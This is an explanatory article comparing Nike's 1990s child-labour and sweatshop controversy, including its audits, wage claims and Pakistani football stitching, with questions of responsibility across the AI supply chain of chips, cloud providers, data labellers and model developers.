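# Who answers for a supply chain: Nike's child-labour controversy and AI chips, cloud and models

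## Nike's contracted factories and the supply chain of AI

Nike, Inc. is an American company that designs and sells sports shoes, clothing and equipment. It sells more athletic footwear and apparel than any other company, and other firms make nearly all of it. In the 1990s journalists and labour campaigners reported low pay, unsafe conditions and child labour at these firms. Nike first replied that the firms were independent and responsible for their own workers. The public was not persuaded, and Nike abandoned this position. It wrote labour rules for its suppliers, began to inspect them and set up a corporate responsibility department. The episode is now a common example in arguments over how far a company is responsible for its supply chain, the network of organisations that supply one another to produce a finished product or service.

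AI also has a supply chain. Some companies design or manufacture chips, while others rent out computing, label data, train models or build products on those models. When something goes wrong, each can usually name another company that was more directly involved in the harm. Since 2023, academics, a newspaper columnist and a former Nike executive have compared AI companies with the Nike of the 1990s. Some are concerned about the badly paid people who prepare training data, others about what AI products may do to the public. Nike's history fits the first concern much better than the second.

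### How Nike made shoes without factories

Phil Knight, Nike's co-founder, worked out the business model as a student at Stanford Business School in the early 1960s. Japanese manufacturers were then taking over the American market for appliances and electronics, while the big shoe companies still ran factories in high-cost countries such as Germany and the United States. Knight reasoned that a firm that bought its shoes in Japan could undersell the established brands, according to *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006), a study that drew on Nike's own factory inspections. His first advertisement, in 1964, openly attributed the price of $6.95 a pair to "low Japanese labor costs", as ProPublica and The Oregonian reported in a 2026 investigation of pay at Nike's suppliers.

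That year Knight and Bill Bowerman put $500 each into Blue Ribbon Sports, which imported running shoes from the Japanese maker Onitsuka Tiger. By the early 1970s sales had reached almost $2 million. The company then parted from Onitsuka and began to design its own shoes for other firms to make. It launched the Nike brand in 1972 and renamed itself Nike in 1978. Nike is what writers on trade call a lead firm, a company that designs, brands and orders products that others make. The contractors that make them are independent businesses with their own managers and payrolls, and they may pass some of the work to subcontractors.

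Nike has repeatedly moved its orders to countries with lower costs. Costs in Japan rose through the 1970s, as labour grew scarce, oil prices jumped and the exchange rate moved against American buyers. Nike opened its own factories in Maine and New Hampshire, closed them in the early 1980s, and by 1982 was getting 86% of its athletic shoes from Korea and Taiwan. When costs rose there too, it urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. According to a 1988 US State Department report cited by ProPublica, the daily minimum wage was $33 in Tokyo, $14 in Taiwan and $8 in South Korea, but only about $1 in Jakarta.

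In this last move, Nike guaranteed its main suppliers a volume of business at the new plants and stationed its own employees there to help monitor quality and production. This is a clear case of leverage, the power of one firm to change what another does through orders, price, contract terms or withdrawal. Employees monitoring quality were not necessarily checking workers' ages, so their presence does not settle what Nike knew about working conditions. But the factories were independent mainly in the legal sense, since Nike had helped to set them up and had its own people on the shop floor.

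By the mid-2000s Nike had 24,291 direct employees, and its products came from more than 800 factories with over 600,000 workers in 51 countries, or about 25 factory workers for each Nike employee. ProPublica now puts the contract workforce at roughly 1.2 million, in nearly 700 factories. Nike's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, lists about 73,000 Nike employees, including shop and part-time staff. Fifteen contractors make Nike-brand shoes, and four of them account for about 60% of the output. Vietnam produces 52% of the shoes, Indonesia 27% and China 16%. The contractors buy rubber, foam, leather and textiles from another tier of manufacturers, and Nike deals with most of those only indirectly.

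### The contractor defence

The contractor defence is the claim that a company does not answer for harm to workers because another firm employs them. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Firms*, Thomas Kochan of MIT summarises Nike's first response as "these are contractors, not Nike employees". This is Kochan's wording, not a documented company statement, but companies across the sporting-goods trade were talking this way. Schanberg (1996), in *Six Cents an Hour*, a Life magazine article about children who stitched footballs in Pakistan, noted that the companies were fond of the word "out", as in "outsourcing" and "subcontracting out", and translated it as "Somebody else hires the children, not us."

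Schanberg's reporting on Adidas shows how the defence works in a chain of firms, where each can point to someone further down. An Adidas spokesman said that the company owned no factories and licensed its football production through Molten, a Japanese sporting-goods firm, which found the manufacturers. Molten's manufacturer was Sublime, in Sialkot, Pakistan. Sublime's chairman had previously said that he had no authority to stop children working in the villages, where foremen ran the sheds in which men and children sewed the panels together.

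The defence has some merit. The contractor does hire the workers, pay them and set their hours, and a buyer that takes a small share of a factory's output may not be able to change much. Even the Campaign for Labor Rights, a critic of Nike, conceded this for footballs. It wrote in a January 1997 report, reproduced in *Academics Studying Adidas, Reebok, and Nike* on the website Academics Studying Nike, that neither Nike nor Reebok was the main customer of its football contractor in Pakistan, so each had limited say over it. In shoes, Nike could promise enough orders to move production from one country to another. If leverage creates responsibility, the defence was weaker for shoes than for footballs, although Nike's legal relationship with the contractor was much the same in both.

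### The supply chain of AI

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of who supplies whom in AI. The paper defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient as downstream. The terms are relative, so a cloud company is downstream of a chip maker and upstream of a model developer.

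Far upstream, companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips that run AI, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures chips. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy chips in bulk and rent out the computing. Data-labelling firms such as Scale AI supply the examples, corrections and ratings from which models learn, and people on low hourly pay do much of that work. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use these inputs to train large general-purpose models. Deployers then build the models into products for businesses, governments and the public, the users at the downstream end.

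Cen and colleagues mapped the links between these organisations by running automated web searches for each of 36 model developers, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted every relationship it found in the pages, such as a sale, an investment or a partnership. The dataset covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations and other actors. Removing rare names, unclear links and duplicates left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check four because the sources were no longer available, and one gave the wrong status for a deal.

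The map's entries are mostly reliable, but its coverage is weaker. It rests on public documents, mainly in English, and Cen and colleagues say it is densest around the large model developers. A private contract between a labelling firm and a subcontractor in Nairobi or Manila would seldom appear in it, so the map is probably thinnest where a scandal like Nike's would start. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), a study of expert views on the chip industry, found a similar gap there. It describes technology companies as knowing rather little about labour conditions far upstream. According to legal research it cites, lead firms themselves impose much of the secrecy through non-disclosure agreements. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, adds that harms from the use of AI draw far more attention than human rights violations in the making of it.

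The AI supply chain is also better described as a network. Cen and colleagues treat it as one because some links run in loops, where no company is plainly upstream or downstream. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and also builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so it is both an investor and a customer. Data labelling has similar ties. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, reported in March 2026 that big technology companies invest in the vendors that employ data workers and list those vendors in their cloud marketplaces. Nike neither owns nor operates the overseas factories that make its goods. An AI company that holds a stake in its labelling contractor has a harder time than Nike denying responsibility for the contractor's workers.

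### The customer defence

Sellers of chips, computing or models can make a different argument, the customer defence, which is that a seller does not answer for harm done with its product because the customer chose how to use it. A chip maker can say this about the laboratory or army that ends up with its chips, a cloud provider about the organisation that rents its servers, and a model developer about the business that builds a product on its model.

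A company that uses the contractor defence points upstream to a supplier, and one that uses the customer defence points downstream to a buyer. A model developer can do both, naming the labelling firm when the question is about data workers and the deployer when it is about a harmful product. AI sales also tend to pass through several companies. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's Azure. In such a case, OpenAI could point to Microsoft and Microsoft to ByteDance. If both defences held without limit at every link, only the last employer at one end and the last user at the other would be left to answer, and these are often the smallest and poorest in the chain.

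Nike's critics had little reason to bring up the second defence, because nobody was complaining about what customers did with the shoes. The history of the 1990s is therefore direct evidence only of how the contractor defence fares in public. For chips, cloud and models it is an analogy, and applying it to them needs an argument. One possible argument is again leverage. A lead firm has leverage over its contractors because it can take its orders elsewhere, and a seller has it over buyers who cannot easily go elsewhere, which is more often the case in AI than in most industries. Chips and computing form the most concentrated part of the map by Cen and colleagues, with 740 companies that are as concentrated as about 18 equal firms would be. They counted documented relationships, not sales, and expect that a measure based on revenue would show higher concentration. Power over a customer's supply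 may still not amount to power over the customer's conduct, since a chip maker can refuse to sell but may have no means of seeing what a chip does after delivery.

### Where the comparison comes from

*Thinking Upstream*, a short position paper by Widder and Wong (2023), opened by comparing two companies' replies to criticism. Nike had at first disavowed the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. OpenAI, criticised because Kenyan workers had reportedly earned less than $2 an hour to filter traumatic material for ChatGPT, answered in part that a subcontractor had managed their pay and mental health care. The replies are similar, and Widder and Wong used them to argue that AI ethics focuses too much on a system's design and effects and too little on the conditions of its production. They proposed compulsory disclosure, government purchasing rules and pressure from customers who ask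 how much the annotators earned, but conceded that critics doubt whether documentation alone will influence suppliers. The paper also described an early form of the customer defence among developers whom Widder and Dawn Nafus had interviewed. Those near the top of the chain thought their work too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, and those further down felt unequipped to fix what they had inherited.

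Widder and Wong misdescribe the famous photograph when they write of children "pictured sewing its running shoes in the early 1990s". It dates from 1996 and shows a football. Marie Dorigny took it for Schanberg's article, and the caption identifies a twelve-year-old boy, Tariq, stitching leather pieces in the Pakistani village of Mahotra for 60 cents a ball. The difference matters for the comparison with AI because Nike had its own staff in the factories that made its shoes, while the footballs came from village sheds through a string of middlemen. The correction applies only to the photograph. Schanberg also mentions that journalists and labour officials had documented children under 14 on Indonesian assembly lines that made $100 basketball shoes, though he names no company and describes no case.

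In the Taipei Times (2024), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared data workers to the people who made Nike's shoes, asking readers to imagine a boy sewing tennis shoes in a dim warehouse. Olson worried that nobody can picture data labelling as vividly, which makes it harder for the workers' advocates to rally support. The column also describes labelling firms that set out to lift people from poverty but could not get corporate customers to pay higher rates as competition grew. SOMO likewise says that technology companies affect data workers' pay and job security without employing them, through price pressure, tight deadlines and the shifting of contracts between vendors, all of which Nike's contractors would have recognised.

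Maria Eitel drew a different lesson. Eitel became Nike's first vice president of corporate responsibility in 1998, and in August 2023 wrote an essay on AI for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion pieces to newspapers. Eitel, in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI*, hardly touches on suppliers. The comparisons are with an untested aircraft, a toxic drug and the opioid OxyContin, so the subject is harm from the product, and the question is why companies may sell something that they themselves warn could cause human extinction. Eitel wanted each AI company to commit within 90 days, under threat of painful fines, to a plan that answered five questions:

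- What unanticipated consequences might AI have?
- How is the company reducing each risk it has identified?
- How can regulators monitor the company and hold it to account?
- What resources do regulators need for that work?
- How will anyone know that the guardrails are working?

Eitel sees speed as the main difference between Nike and AI, because Nike's crisis unfolded slowly enough for the company to learn from it. Eitel credits Nike's change to outside pressure together with an internal commitment to do the right thing, which was Eitel's own job there, and places much of the hope for AI in decisions that companies make in private. On MIT OpenCourseWare, Kochan gives the pressure more of the credit, saying that Nike's executives saw the share price fall as critical coverage grew and that MIT research on Nike's suppliers found campaigners' pressure essential to everything that followed.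 According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Hewlett Packard and other electronics firms were among the companies that took similar steps under similar pressure. Part of the computer industry had therefore adopted Nike's remedy for its own factories well before anyone proposed it for AI.

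## What Nike said, knew and did: the documents from 1991 to 2026

The campaign against Nike began over wages, several years before the photograph of the football stitcher. In 1989 Jeff Ballinger, an American lawyer and former textile union organiser, used a $40,000 US aid grant to find out whether Indonesia's export factories paid the legal minimum. *Strategic Public Relations, Sweatshops, and the Making of a Global Movement* (Bullert, 2000) reports that about 56% of the companies did not, and that Nike's contractors were among the worst. A second grant, of $600,000, paid for a survey covering 165,000 workers. Ballinger then concentrated on Nike because he figured he had more leverage with an American sportswear company than with Indonesia's authoritarian government, according to Willamette Week's *Nike's Achilles' Heel*.

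In August 1992 Harper's Magazine printed Ballinger's annotated copy of a pay stub belonging to Sadisah, an Indonesian woman who made Nike shoes for 14 cents an hour, or $1.03 for a day of seven and a half hours. Ballinger put the labour cost of an $80 pair at about 12 cents. But in 1996 Cicih Sukaesih, whom an Indonesian contractor had fired for helping to organise a walk-out over pay, toured American shoe shops and told audiences that her colleagues made an $80 pair for $1.33, eleven times Ballinger's figure. Even $1.33 is under 2% of the shop price, so both figures support the point that workers received little of the money, but neither comes with a payroll that a reader could check.

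Few Americans heard about this at first. Bullert counts only 21 US press articles from 1989 to 1995 that linked Nike to strikes in Indonesia.

### Two replies at once

In 1992 Nike wrote a code of conduct, the labour and safety rules that its suppliers had to follow, and in 1994 it hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check factories against it. Contractors also signed a memorandum of understanding certifying that they obeyed local law on wages, overtime, child labour and safety, used no forced labour, and would show Nike their records on request. The memorandum made contractors responsible for complying, which suited the contractor defence, but Nike's ability to make them sign it also showed that it had some say over what happened in their factories.

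Nike's public statements relied on that influence. *Business and Human Rights in a Time of Change* (Avery, 1999) quotes the company as claiming that the code "binds its production subcontractors", that Ernst & Young inspected every subcontractor systematically and without warning, and that the inspections had found compliance "in all material terms". This differed from the contractor defence because Nike was now claiming that conditions were good and that it had checked, which evidence could refute.

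Nike still made the older argument, though. The bluntest version on record, "We don't make shoes", comes from 1997, five years after the code. In a 2018 book, excerpted by Literary Hub as *The Student Movements That Went Toe-to-Toe With Nike*, Joshua Hunt gives it as Nike's response to the death of Nguyen Thi Thu Phuong, a 23-year-old Vietnamese worker who was killed when a nearby sewing machine broke apart and a piece of metal pierced her heart.

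Nike's dealings with its contractors are hard to reconcile with "We don't make shoes". Nike had its own staff in the plants, and Knight later said it had "quite a bit of input" into how the new factories in Southeast Asia looked. In April 1997, when the minimum wage rose from $2.26 to $2.46 a day, three Indonesian contractors asked for an exemption. Nike refused and told them to pay, and its spokesman said they had every incentive to comply because Nike accounted for all their business. Nike could make these contractors pay the minimum wage, though it apparently did not control workers' total pay. The same month, 10,000 workers at one Indonesian supplier went on strike over inadequate pay, according to Labor Alerts' *Labor protests continue at Nike factories* (1997).

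By then the story had reached a large audience. Global Exchange, a human rights group in San Francisco, had raised the money for Sukaesih's tour in July 1996. Its publicist interested the New York Times columnist Bob Herbert, who wrote about the case just before she arrived. Life had also published Schanberg's article on the football stitchers that year. On 2 August, with Knight present, President Clinton announced measures on working conditions in the clothing industry (*Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Working Conditions in the Apparel Industry*, 1996). This led to a task force of companies, unions and campaigners that would try to write common standards.

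Nike also sent two outside directors, the historian Jill Ker Conway and the basketball coach John Thompson, to visit factories in Indonesia and Vietnam just before its 1996 shareholder meeting. Conway reported that contractors treated workers fairly. Ballinger, writing in Multinational Monitor's *Nike Does It To Vietnam* (1997), objected that Nike had organised the tour and supplied the translators. At the meeting, Knight told shareholders that a worker in Vietnam had been hit "on the arm", but Vietnamese newspapers had reported that a supervisor beat 15 workers about the head with part of a shoe. Ballinger was by then a campaigner arguing against Nike, but the newspapers had little reason to exaggerate, because the Vietnamese government controlled them and badly wanted foreign investment.

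### The audit Nike kept to itself

In January 1997 Ernst & Young sent Nike's managers in Ho Chi Minh City a confidential report on Tae Kwang Vina, a Korean-owned plant with about 10,000 workers that had begun making Nike shoes in 1995. Ernst & Young's *Environmental and Labor Practice Audit* (1997) is the best single document in the controversy, because Nike commissioned it and the firm had no wish to embarrass a client.

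Ernst & Young reported chemical readings from a provincial health centre. In several sections, toluene, a solvent used to clean soles, was at 6 to 177 times the Vietnamese limit. Acetone was at 6 to 18 times its limit. More than half the workers in the chemical sections wore no protective mask or gloves, and none had training in what they were handling. Ernst & Young also checked the payroll and found that workers with heart, skin or breathing trouble had not been moved away from the chemicals after a medical check in May 1996.

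The auditors noted 48 cases of work beyond the legal maximum and an average of 267 hours a month. None of the 50 workers they sampled was under 15, which they gave as the legal minimum age, but the personnel register listed 104 people under 18, against the factory's own policy. They still wrote that the factory had complied with Nike's code of conduct and memorandum, which required contractors to obey local law. This may be because, as they noted on their last page, they had carried out only the procedures Nike had instructed them to perform, and made no comment on whether these were sufficient.

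That spring Nike sent Andrew Young, a civil rights leader and former US ambassador to the United Nations, to tour its Asian suppliers. Young visited 12 factories by Avery's count and 15 by another, but not Tae Kwang Vina. In his report, published in June, he found that workers knew too little about their rights, few managers spoke the local language, and Nike had too few supervisors on site. But he judged that Nike was "doing a good job", and Nike printed this in full-page newspaper advertisements. Critics pointed out that the visits lasted three or four hours, that factories knew of them beforehand, and that Young talked to workers on the premises through Nike's interpreters. The report also left out wages. Vietnam Labor Watch, a group of Vietnamese Americans, had gone to Vietnam a few weeks earlier at Nike's invitation. Besides taking the official tour, it made surprise visits to four plants,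 including Tae Kwang Vina, and interviewed 35 workers, according to its report *Nike Labor Practices in Vietnam*.

In September Knight told shareholders, "We're running essentially good factories" (Sports Business Daily, 1997). In November the audit leaked to the press through Dara O'Rourke, an environmental consultant who had visited the plant three times for a United Nations agency. The New York Times report *Nike Shoe Plant in Vietnam Is Called Unsafe for Workers* (Greenhouse, 1997) quoted a Nike spokesman, who said the leak "shows our system of monitoring works" because Nike had found the problems first and acted on them. Nike said it had cut the working week from 65 hours to 45 and installed more fans. But its labour practices manager in Vietnam admitted that nobody had measured the chemicals again, so ten months after reading that toluene was at up to 177 times the limit, Nike did not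 know the current level.

O'Rourke criticised the auditors as much as Nike. They had interviewed workers who were afraid to speak candidly, and had blamed many accidents on "carelessness" without asking why training was so poor. Mother Jones' *Leaked Audit* (1997) reported that workers told O'Rourke about forced overtime and physical abuse in confidential conversations away from the plant. O'Rourke later accompanied Nike's next auditor on inspections, and *Monitoring the Monitors* (O'Rourke, 2000) found that this auditor also missed major problems, including hazardous chemicals.

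Journalists also made mistakes about the Ernst & Young audit. Greenhouse wrote that 77% of employees had respiratory problems, and others have repeated it. The figure refers to 128 of the 165 people examined in three sections that handled chemicals, not to the whole workforce of 10,000. The New York Times also called toluene a carcinogen, which Ernst & Young did not. Hunt writes that Nike had known for months exactly how to prevent deaths like Phuong's, but the audit does not support this. Ernst & Young warned about accidents and poor training at what Hunt identifies as the same factory, but it described the machines as new and well covered.

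The documents leave unclear how much Nike's leaders knew when they praised their factories in 1997. The covering letter shows that the audit went to two managers in Vietnam, but not who read it in Oregon. Young's colleague Doug Gatlin said that the team knew of Ernst & Young's work but "didn't see or read all of the reports" before travelling. The documents establish that the company had the information, but they do not prove that Knight lied. An internal email might have settled that question.

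### Whether the campaign cost Nike sales

Nike's revenue grew by about 40% in its 1997 financial year, from about $6.5 billion to $9.2 billion. That year, which ended in May 1997, included Sukaesih's tour, most of the Life coverage and the first big wave of bad press. These figures do not fit the frequent claim that the Life photographs devastated Nike's sales.

In September 1997, two months before the audit leaked, executives said that US footwear sales had slowed considerably and would probably fall for two or three quarters. By the 1999 financial year, revenue was down to $8.8 billion and profit had dropped to $451 million, from about $800 million in 1997. But the Asian financial crisis, which began in the summer of 1997, had cut what Nike's customers there could spend, and Adidas was gaining ground. The student protests don't fit the decline well either, because they peaked in 1999 and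 2000, when revenue was already recovering. It reached $9.5 billion in 2001. Company totals cannot separate the campaign's effect from everything else. That would require comparing sales between places or customers with more and less exposure to the news.

Share prices are somewhat better evidence that the campaign worried Nike's owners. Hunt found that stock analysts in 1997 filled their reports with news about the factories, and some downgraded the shares. But The New York Times attributed a fall in the share price that spring partly to hints of production cuts. This uncertainty may not matter much for the larger question, because a company can give way to pressure before it loses any sales. Nike's representatives in Indonesia said that American public pressure had pushed the company to require better pay and conditions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Close Look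 at Factory for Nikes*.

### The six promises of May 1998

On 12 May 1998 Knight spoke at the National Press Club in Washington and acknowledged that Nike had become synonymous with "slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". *The Nike Controversy*, a student paper by Wilsey and Lichtig, reproduces long passages of the speech. Knight's account of the early days is the contractor defence in its most sympathetic form. He said that Nike had bought less than 10% of the output of its two suppliers in Japan, and that the idea of setting conditions for their factories "never occurred to us". In Southeast Asia, he said, suppliers had built their factories from scratch with Nike's advice. Knight did not draw the conclusion, but the excuse that was fair in 1964 had stopped being fair as Nike's orders grew.

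Knight also found it "pretty funny" that anyone doubted Ernst & Young's independence because, he said, independence was the only reason for an accounting firm to exist. But he was confusing financial audits, which follow standards the client does not write, with the firm's work at Tae Kwang Vina, where Nike had chosen the procedures.

Nike then made six promises. Nike (1999) told shareholders how each had worked out at one factory it had chosen, Tae Kwang Vina, the plant in the leaked audit. In *Still Waiting For Nike To Do It*, written for Global Exchange, Connor (2001) checked the same promises across the supply chain.

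| Promise | Nike in 1999, on Tae Kwang Vina | Connor in 2001, on all suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Air in shoe factories to meet US standards | Solvent use down 67% in three years; about $500,000 spent on ventilation; exposure within US limits | Important progress, but managers know the test dates in advance and Nike does not regularly publish results |
| Minimum age of 18 in shoe factories, 16 elsewhere | Auditors found one 17-year-old, at a stitching subcontractor | Reports of workers under 16 continue |
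| Outside groups to join inspections, with published summaries | Focus groups at a local university; a former critic visited and published a report | One non-profit group has audited one factory |
| Free classes for workers in shoe factories | More than 400 of 10,000 workers enrolled | Most cannot afford to give up overtime to attend |
| Small loans to 4,000 families in four countries | More than 3,200 borrowers in Vietnam and no defaults | Of little use to people who make Nike's goods |
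| University research and open forums | Dartmouth's business school surveyed wages and spending | Nike has refused reputable academics access to factories |

Cleaner air is the best supported of these, since a critic of Nike agrees. The Seattle Times' *Nike chief falls short on pledge to labor* (2001) reported that Global Exchange accepted that health and safety had improved, although it thought Knight had fallen far short overall. The monitoring promise, which campaigners cared about most, fared worst.

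Nike told shareholders that the factory had not needed to change its hiring because the minimum age in Vietnam was already 18. But its own auditors had counted 104 people under 18 there in October 1996. The factory had been hiring them, though many may have worked legally, with their parents' permission.

Knight promised nothing about wages or the length of the working day. That September, shareholders voted down a proposal to tie executives' pay to wages in the Asian factories, and Knight complained that Nike had become "the poster boy of the global economy" (McCall, 1998, *Nike shareholders reject wage proposal*). Nike was willing to use its leverage elsewhere. In its 1998 annual report, under the heading *Corporate Responsibility*, it said that it had dropped eight factories in four countries within a year for breaking the code. Dropping a factory punishes the owner but also puts the workers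 out of a job, which is why Connor criticised Nike for cutting and running from plants once their abuses became public.

### The 2001 report and the factory list

Knight had said in the 1998 speech that child labour had never been a problem at Nike. In October 2001 the company published its first corporate responsibility report, which made headlines for the admission "we blew it" about children in Pakistan. According to Common Dreams' *We Blew It Nike Admits Mistakes Over Child Labor* (2001), Knight now called child labour the "most vexing" of Nike's workplace issues and maintained that its suppliers had only ever employed children by accident. This contradicts his 1998 claim and is strong evidence against it.

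The report is otherwise odd and candid. In the opening letter, Knight conceded that Nike had made mistakes, "more than most", and called the report itself "a bit of a mishmash". He also complained that there was no agreed standard for judging a company's social performance. He was right, but the lack of a standard was also a reason to distrust the report, since Nike had chosen what to measure.

An outsider could not check much of it without knowing where the factories were, and companies had long kept their supplier lists secret. Nike disclosed its factories gradually. Student protesters wanted to know who sewed their universities' sweatshirts, and about 20 months after the speech Knight said Nike had disclosed the locations of 45 factories that made college clothing, as McCall reported for the Associated Press. In 2005 Nike published its full supplier list, and so did Levi Strauss, which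 surprised much of the industry. Reporters and unions could then find a factory without waiting for a disgruntled employee to leak an audit, although the list did not include pay or conditions inside.

Nike continued to use a form of the contractor defence after disclosure. In 2011 workers in Indonesia who made shoes for Converse, a brand that Nike owned, told the Associated Press that supervisors slapped them, threw shoes at them and called them dogs. Nike acknowledged the abuse and said there was little it could do to stop it, according to The Star's *Nike faces new worker abuse claims in Indonesia* (2011). Nike now argued that it lacked leverage over the contractor. This is a better argument than saying the workers were not on its payroll, but it depends on facts about orders and contracts that only Nike and the contractor could see.

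### Twice the minimum wage, 1996 to 2026

Nike has claimed on and off for thirty years that workers in its supplier factories earn, on average, double the minimum wage, and the claim shows how hard a company's statements about its suppliers can be to check. In 1996 a Nike fact sheet gave the median wage in its Indonesian factories as $108.65 a month, more than double the minimum. Knight wrote to The New York Times that June that Nike had paid workers "on average, double the minimum wage", and he made the same claim to CNN and to shareholders. The Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal and Time repeated it.

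ProPublica and The Oregonian looked for the data behind this in 2026 and found none. Nike could not find any either, and said it does not keep factory payroll records from the 1990s. The reporters did find four reports from 1994 to 2001, which were issued by Nike, done at its request or compiled by the US government. None showed average pay in Indonesia more than 37% above the minimum wage.

Ballinger gave Indonesia's monthly minimum wage as $65 in early 1997. Nike's figure of $108.65 is about 1.7 times that, not double, although the fact sheet may have used an earlier, lower minimum. At Tae Kwang Vina in Vietnam, Ernst & Young put average basic pay at $45 a month, against a minimum of $40. Overtime brought most workers to between $54 and $68, still well short of double the minimum. Nike had the Ernst & Young report when critics disputed its wage claims in 1997.

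Marc Kasky, a labour activist in California, sued Nike for false advertising in April 1998 over the wage claim and its statements about safety, punishment and overtime. California law let him sue without showing that Nike had harmed him personally. Nike argued, without defending the facts, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its statements even if they were false, because it had been answering critics on a matter of public debate. Kasky replied that the statements were commercial speech, meant to sell shoes, and that the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that misleads.

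A judge dismissed the case in 1999, but the California Supreme Court revived it three years later. *A new model for social auditing*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, took the decision as a warning against self-promotional responsibility reports. Nike settled in 2003 without admitting fault, agreeing to put $1.5 million towards factory monitoring and programmes for workers. The case decided a good deal about speech in California, but it left the facts about wages in Indonesia unresolved because no court heard evidence on whether the claim was true.

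Nike again reported in 2021 that workers at its main suppliers had average gross pay of 1.9 times the local minimum, based on data for about 700,000 of its 1.2 million contract workers. It does not say which factories it counted. A reporter interviewed about 100 workers from more than ten Indonesian factories, and all earned around the minimum. The sample was not random, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but written records are consistent with their accounts. In 63 pay stubs from three factories, workers averaged 1.1 times the minimum at two factories and 1.4 times at the third. Adidas reports the same range for its own Indonesian suppliers. In Cambodia, a payroll ledger from a former Nike supplier showed that 1% of 3,720 workers earned at least 1.9 times the minimum.

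Nike did not dispute that some workers earn less, and called 1.9 a global average. That average could well be correct. If a quarter of the workers counted earned 1.2 times the minimum, the rest would need to average about 2.1 times, and Puma says its biggest factories in Vietnam pay around double. Unlike Adidas and Puma, Nike has not published pay by country, so an Indonesian worker cannot tell from the figure whether the local factory underpays.

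Nike's other reply is that pay should be judged against a living wage, which covers basic needs and a little more, rather than the minimum wage. It says that 66% of the workers for whom it has data earn a living wage, up from 53% in 2021. The Indonesian workers supported Nike on several other points, saying that its suppliers' factories are clean, pay on time, no longer force overtime, and are better than the local alternatives. But they also said that the pay supports one person, not a family, and one worker guessed that up to 70% of her colleagues had second jobs.

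A ratio to the minimum wage can also hide pay cuts, a weakness that Nike's critics could have stressed more. Minimum wages differ between regions of Indonesia, so a factory that moves to a region with a lower minimum and still pays 1.2 times the minimum has cut its wages without changing the multiple that Nike publishes. *Nike Is Moving Jobs to Low-Wage Regions of Indonesia* (Davis, McMillan and Kish, 2026) found that over the past decade employment at Nike's suppliers had grown fast where the minimum is below one leading estimate of a living wage, and had shrunk overall where it is not.

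## Child labour in Pakistan's football industry: field studies from 1996 to 2010

Many of the people who sewed Nike's footballs were not on any payroll. In the 1990s about three-quarters of the world's hand-stitched balls came from Sialkot, a city in Pakistani Punjab, and roughly 1,450 surrounding villages. Researchers, campaigners and journalists went there repeatedly between 1996 and 2010. Their reports cover two attempts to get children out of the work: a joint programme to register and inspect the stitching, and Nike's decision to drop its main supplier.

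### From the factory to the village

*Soccer Ball Production for Nike in Pakistan* (Siegmann, 2008) describes a supply chain that began with Nike's order to an exporting factory. Workers there backed synthetic sheets with cloth, cut them into panels and printed them. The factory sent the panels to villages for stitching, which takes the most labour, then checked, washed and packed the sewn balls. Until the late 1980s workers had cut and pierced leather panels by hand. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Missed the Goal for Workers* (2010) reports that synthetic panels with ready-made holes took less skill to sew, which made it easier to move the work into homes.

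Middlemen, known locally as makers, took panels and thread to the villages and paid for each finished ball. *Sialkot, Pakistan: The Football Industry* (Poos, 1999), a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, puts the rate at 20 to 35 rupees, depending on quality, and average output at 3.5 balls a day. Some employers also lent stitchers 5,000 to 8,000 rupees, or two to four months' earnings. By custom, a woman who had taken such a loan could not stitch for anyone else.

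This arrangement hid child labour because everyone above the household tracked only the number of balls. The maker did not need to know who in a family had done the sewing, the factory dealt with the maker, and Nike dealt with the factory. Nike itself explained in a November 1996 press release that stitchers paid by the ball often took the work home for their families, and that this was where underage labour came in. According to Cahn's *Child Labour*, the exporters first denied that children stitched at all, claiming that children's hands were too weak to pull the thread through.

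For the June 1996 issue of Life, Schanberg posed as an American who wanted to make footballs for export and went to Mahotra with a Pakistani human rights worker. From the jeep, Schanberg saw a dozen children and men in a roadside shed, sewing balls with Nike's swoosh on them. This is good evidence that children made Nike balls in one village on one day, and that a real buyer could have found out by visiting. The article's title gives the pay as six cents an hour, while its main caption gives it as 60 cents a ball. The two figures agree only if a ball took a child about ten hours, which fits the caption's statement that one took most of a day.

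The usual estimate is that more than 7,000 children aged 5 to 14 stitched footballs in Pakistan. It comes from a 1996 survey by the government of Punjab, which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, paid for. The International Labor Rights Fund's *Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry* (1999) adds that these children stitched full time, some for 10 or 11 hours a day, and earned 20 to 22 rupees a ball, then about 50 to 55 cents. Lund-Thomsen and Nadvi's *Clusters, Chains and Compliance* reports other estimates, from 5,000 to 17,000.

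A 1994 US Labor Department study, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Taking Aim at Soccer Balls Made in Pakistan*, found that children under 16 did 20 to 25% of the work on 35 million balls a year. This allows a rough check on the figure of 7,000 children. If each child sewed two or three balls a day for 300 days a year, they would sew about 5 million, or 15% of the total. That is not far below the American estimate, given that it also counted 15-year-olds.

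Save the Children UK's *Stitching Footballs* (1997) drew on a survey of 428 households to find out why children stitched. It reported that 81% of the children were helping their families pay for basic needs such as food and clothing. Any remedy that took the work away would therefore also take income from families that needed it.

### The Atlanta Agreement

Nike acted first, opening a stitching centre for nearly 500 people with its supplier, Saga Sports, in the village of Seokee in November 1996. Saga would hire the stitchers directly, check their identity papers, and give them meals, transport and medical care. On 14 February 1997, the ILO, UNICEF and the Sialkot Chamber of Commerce and Industry signed an agreement in Atlanta to apply a similar idea to the whole district within 18 months.

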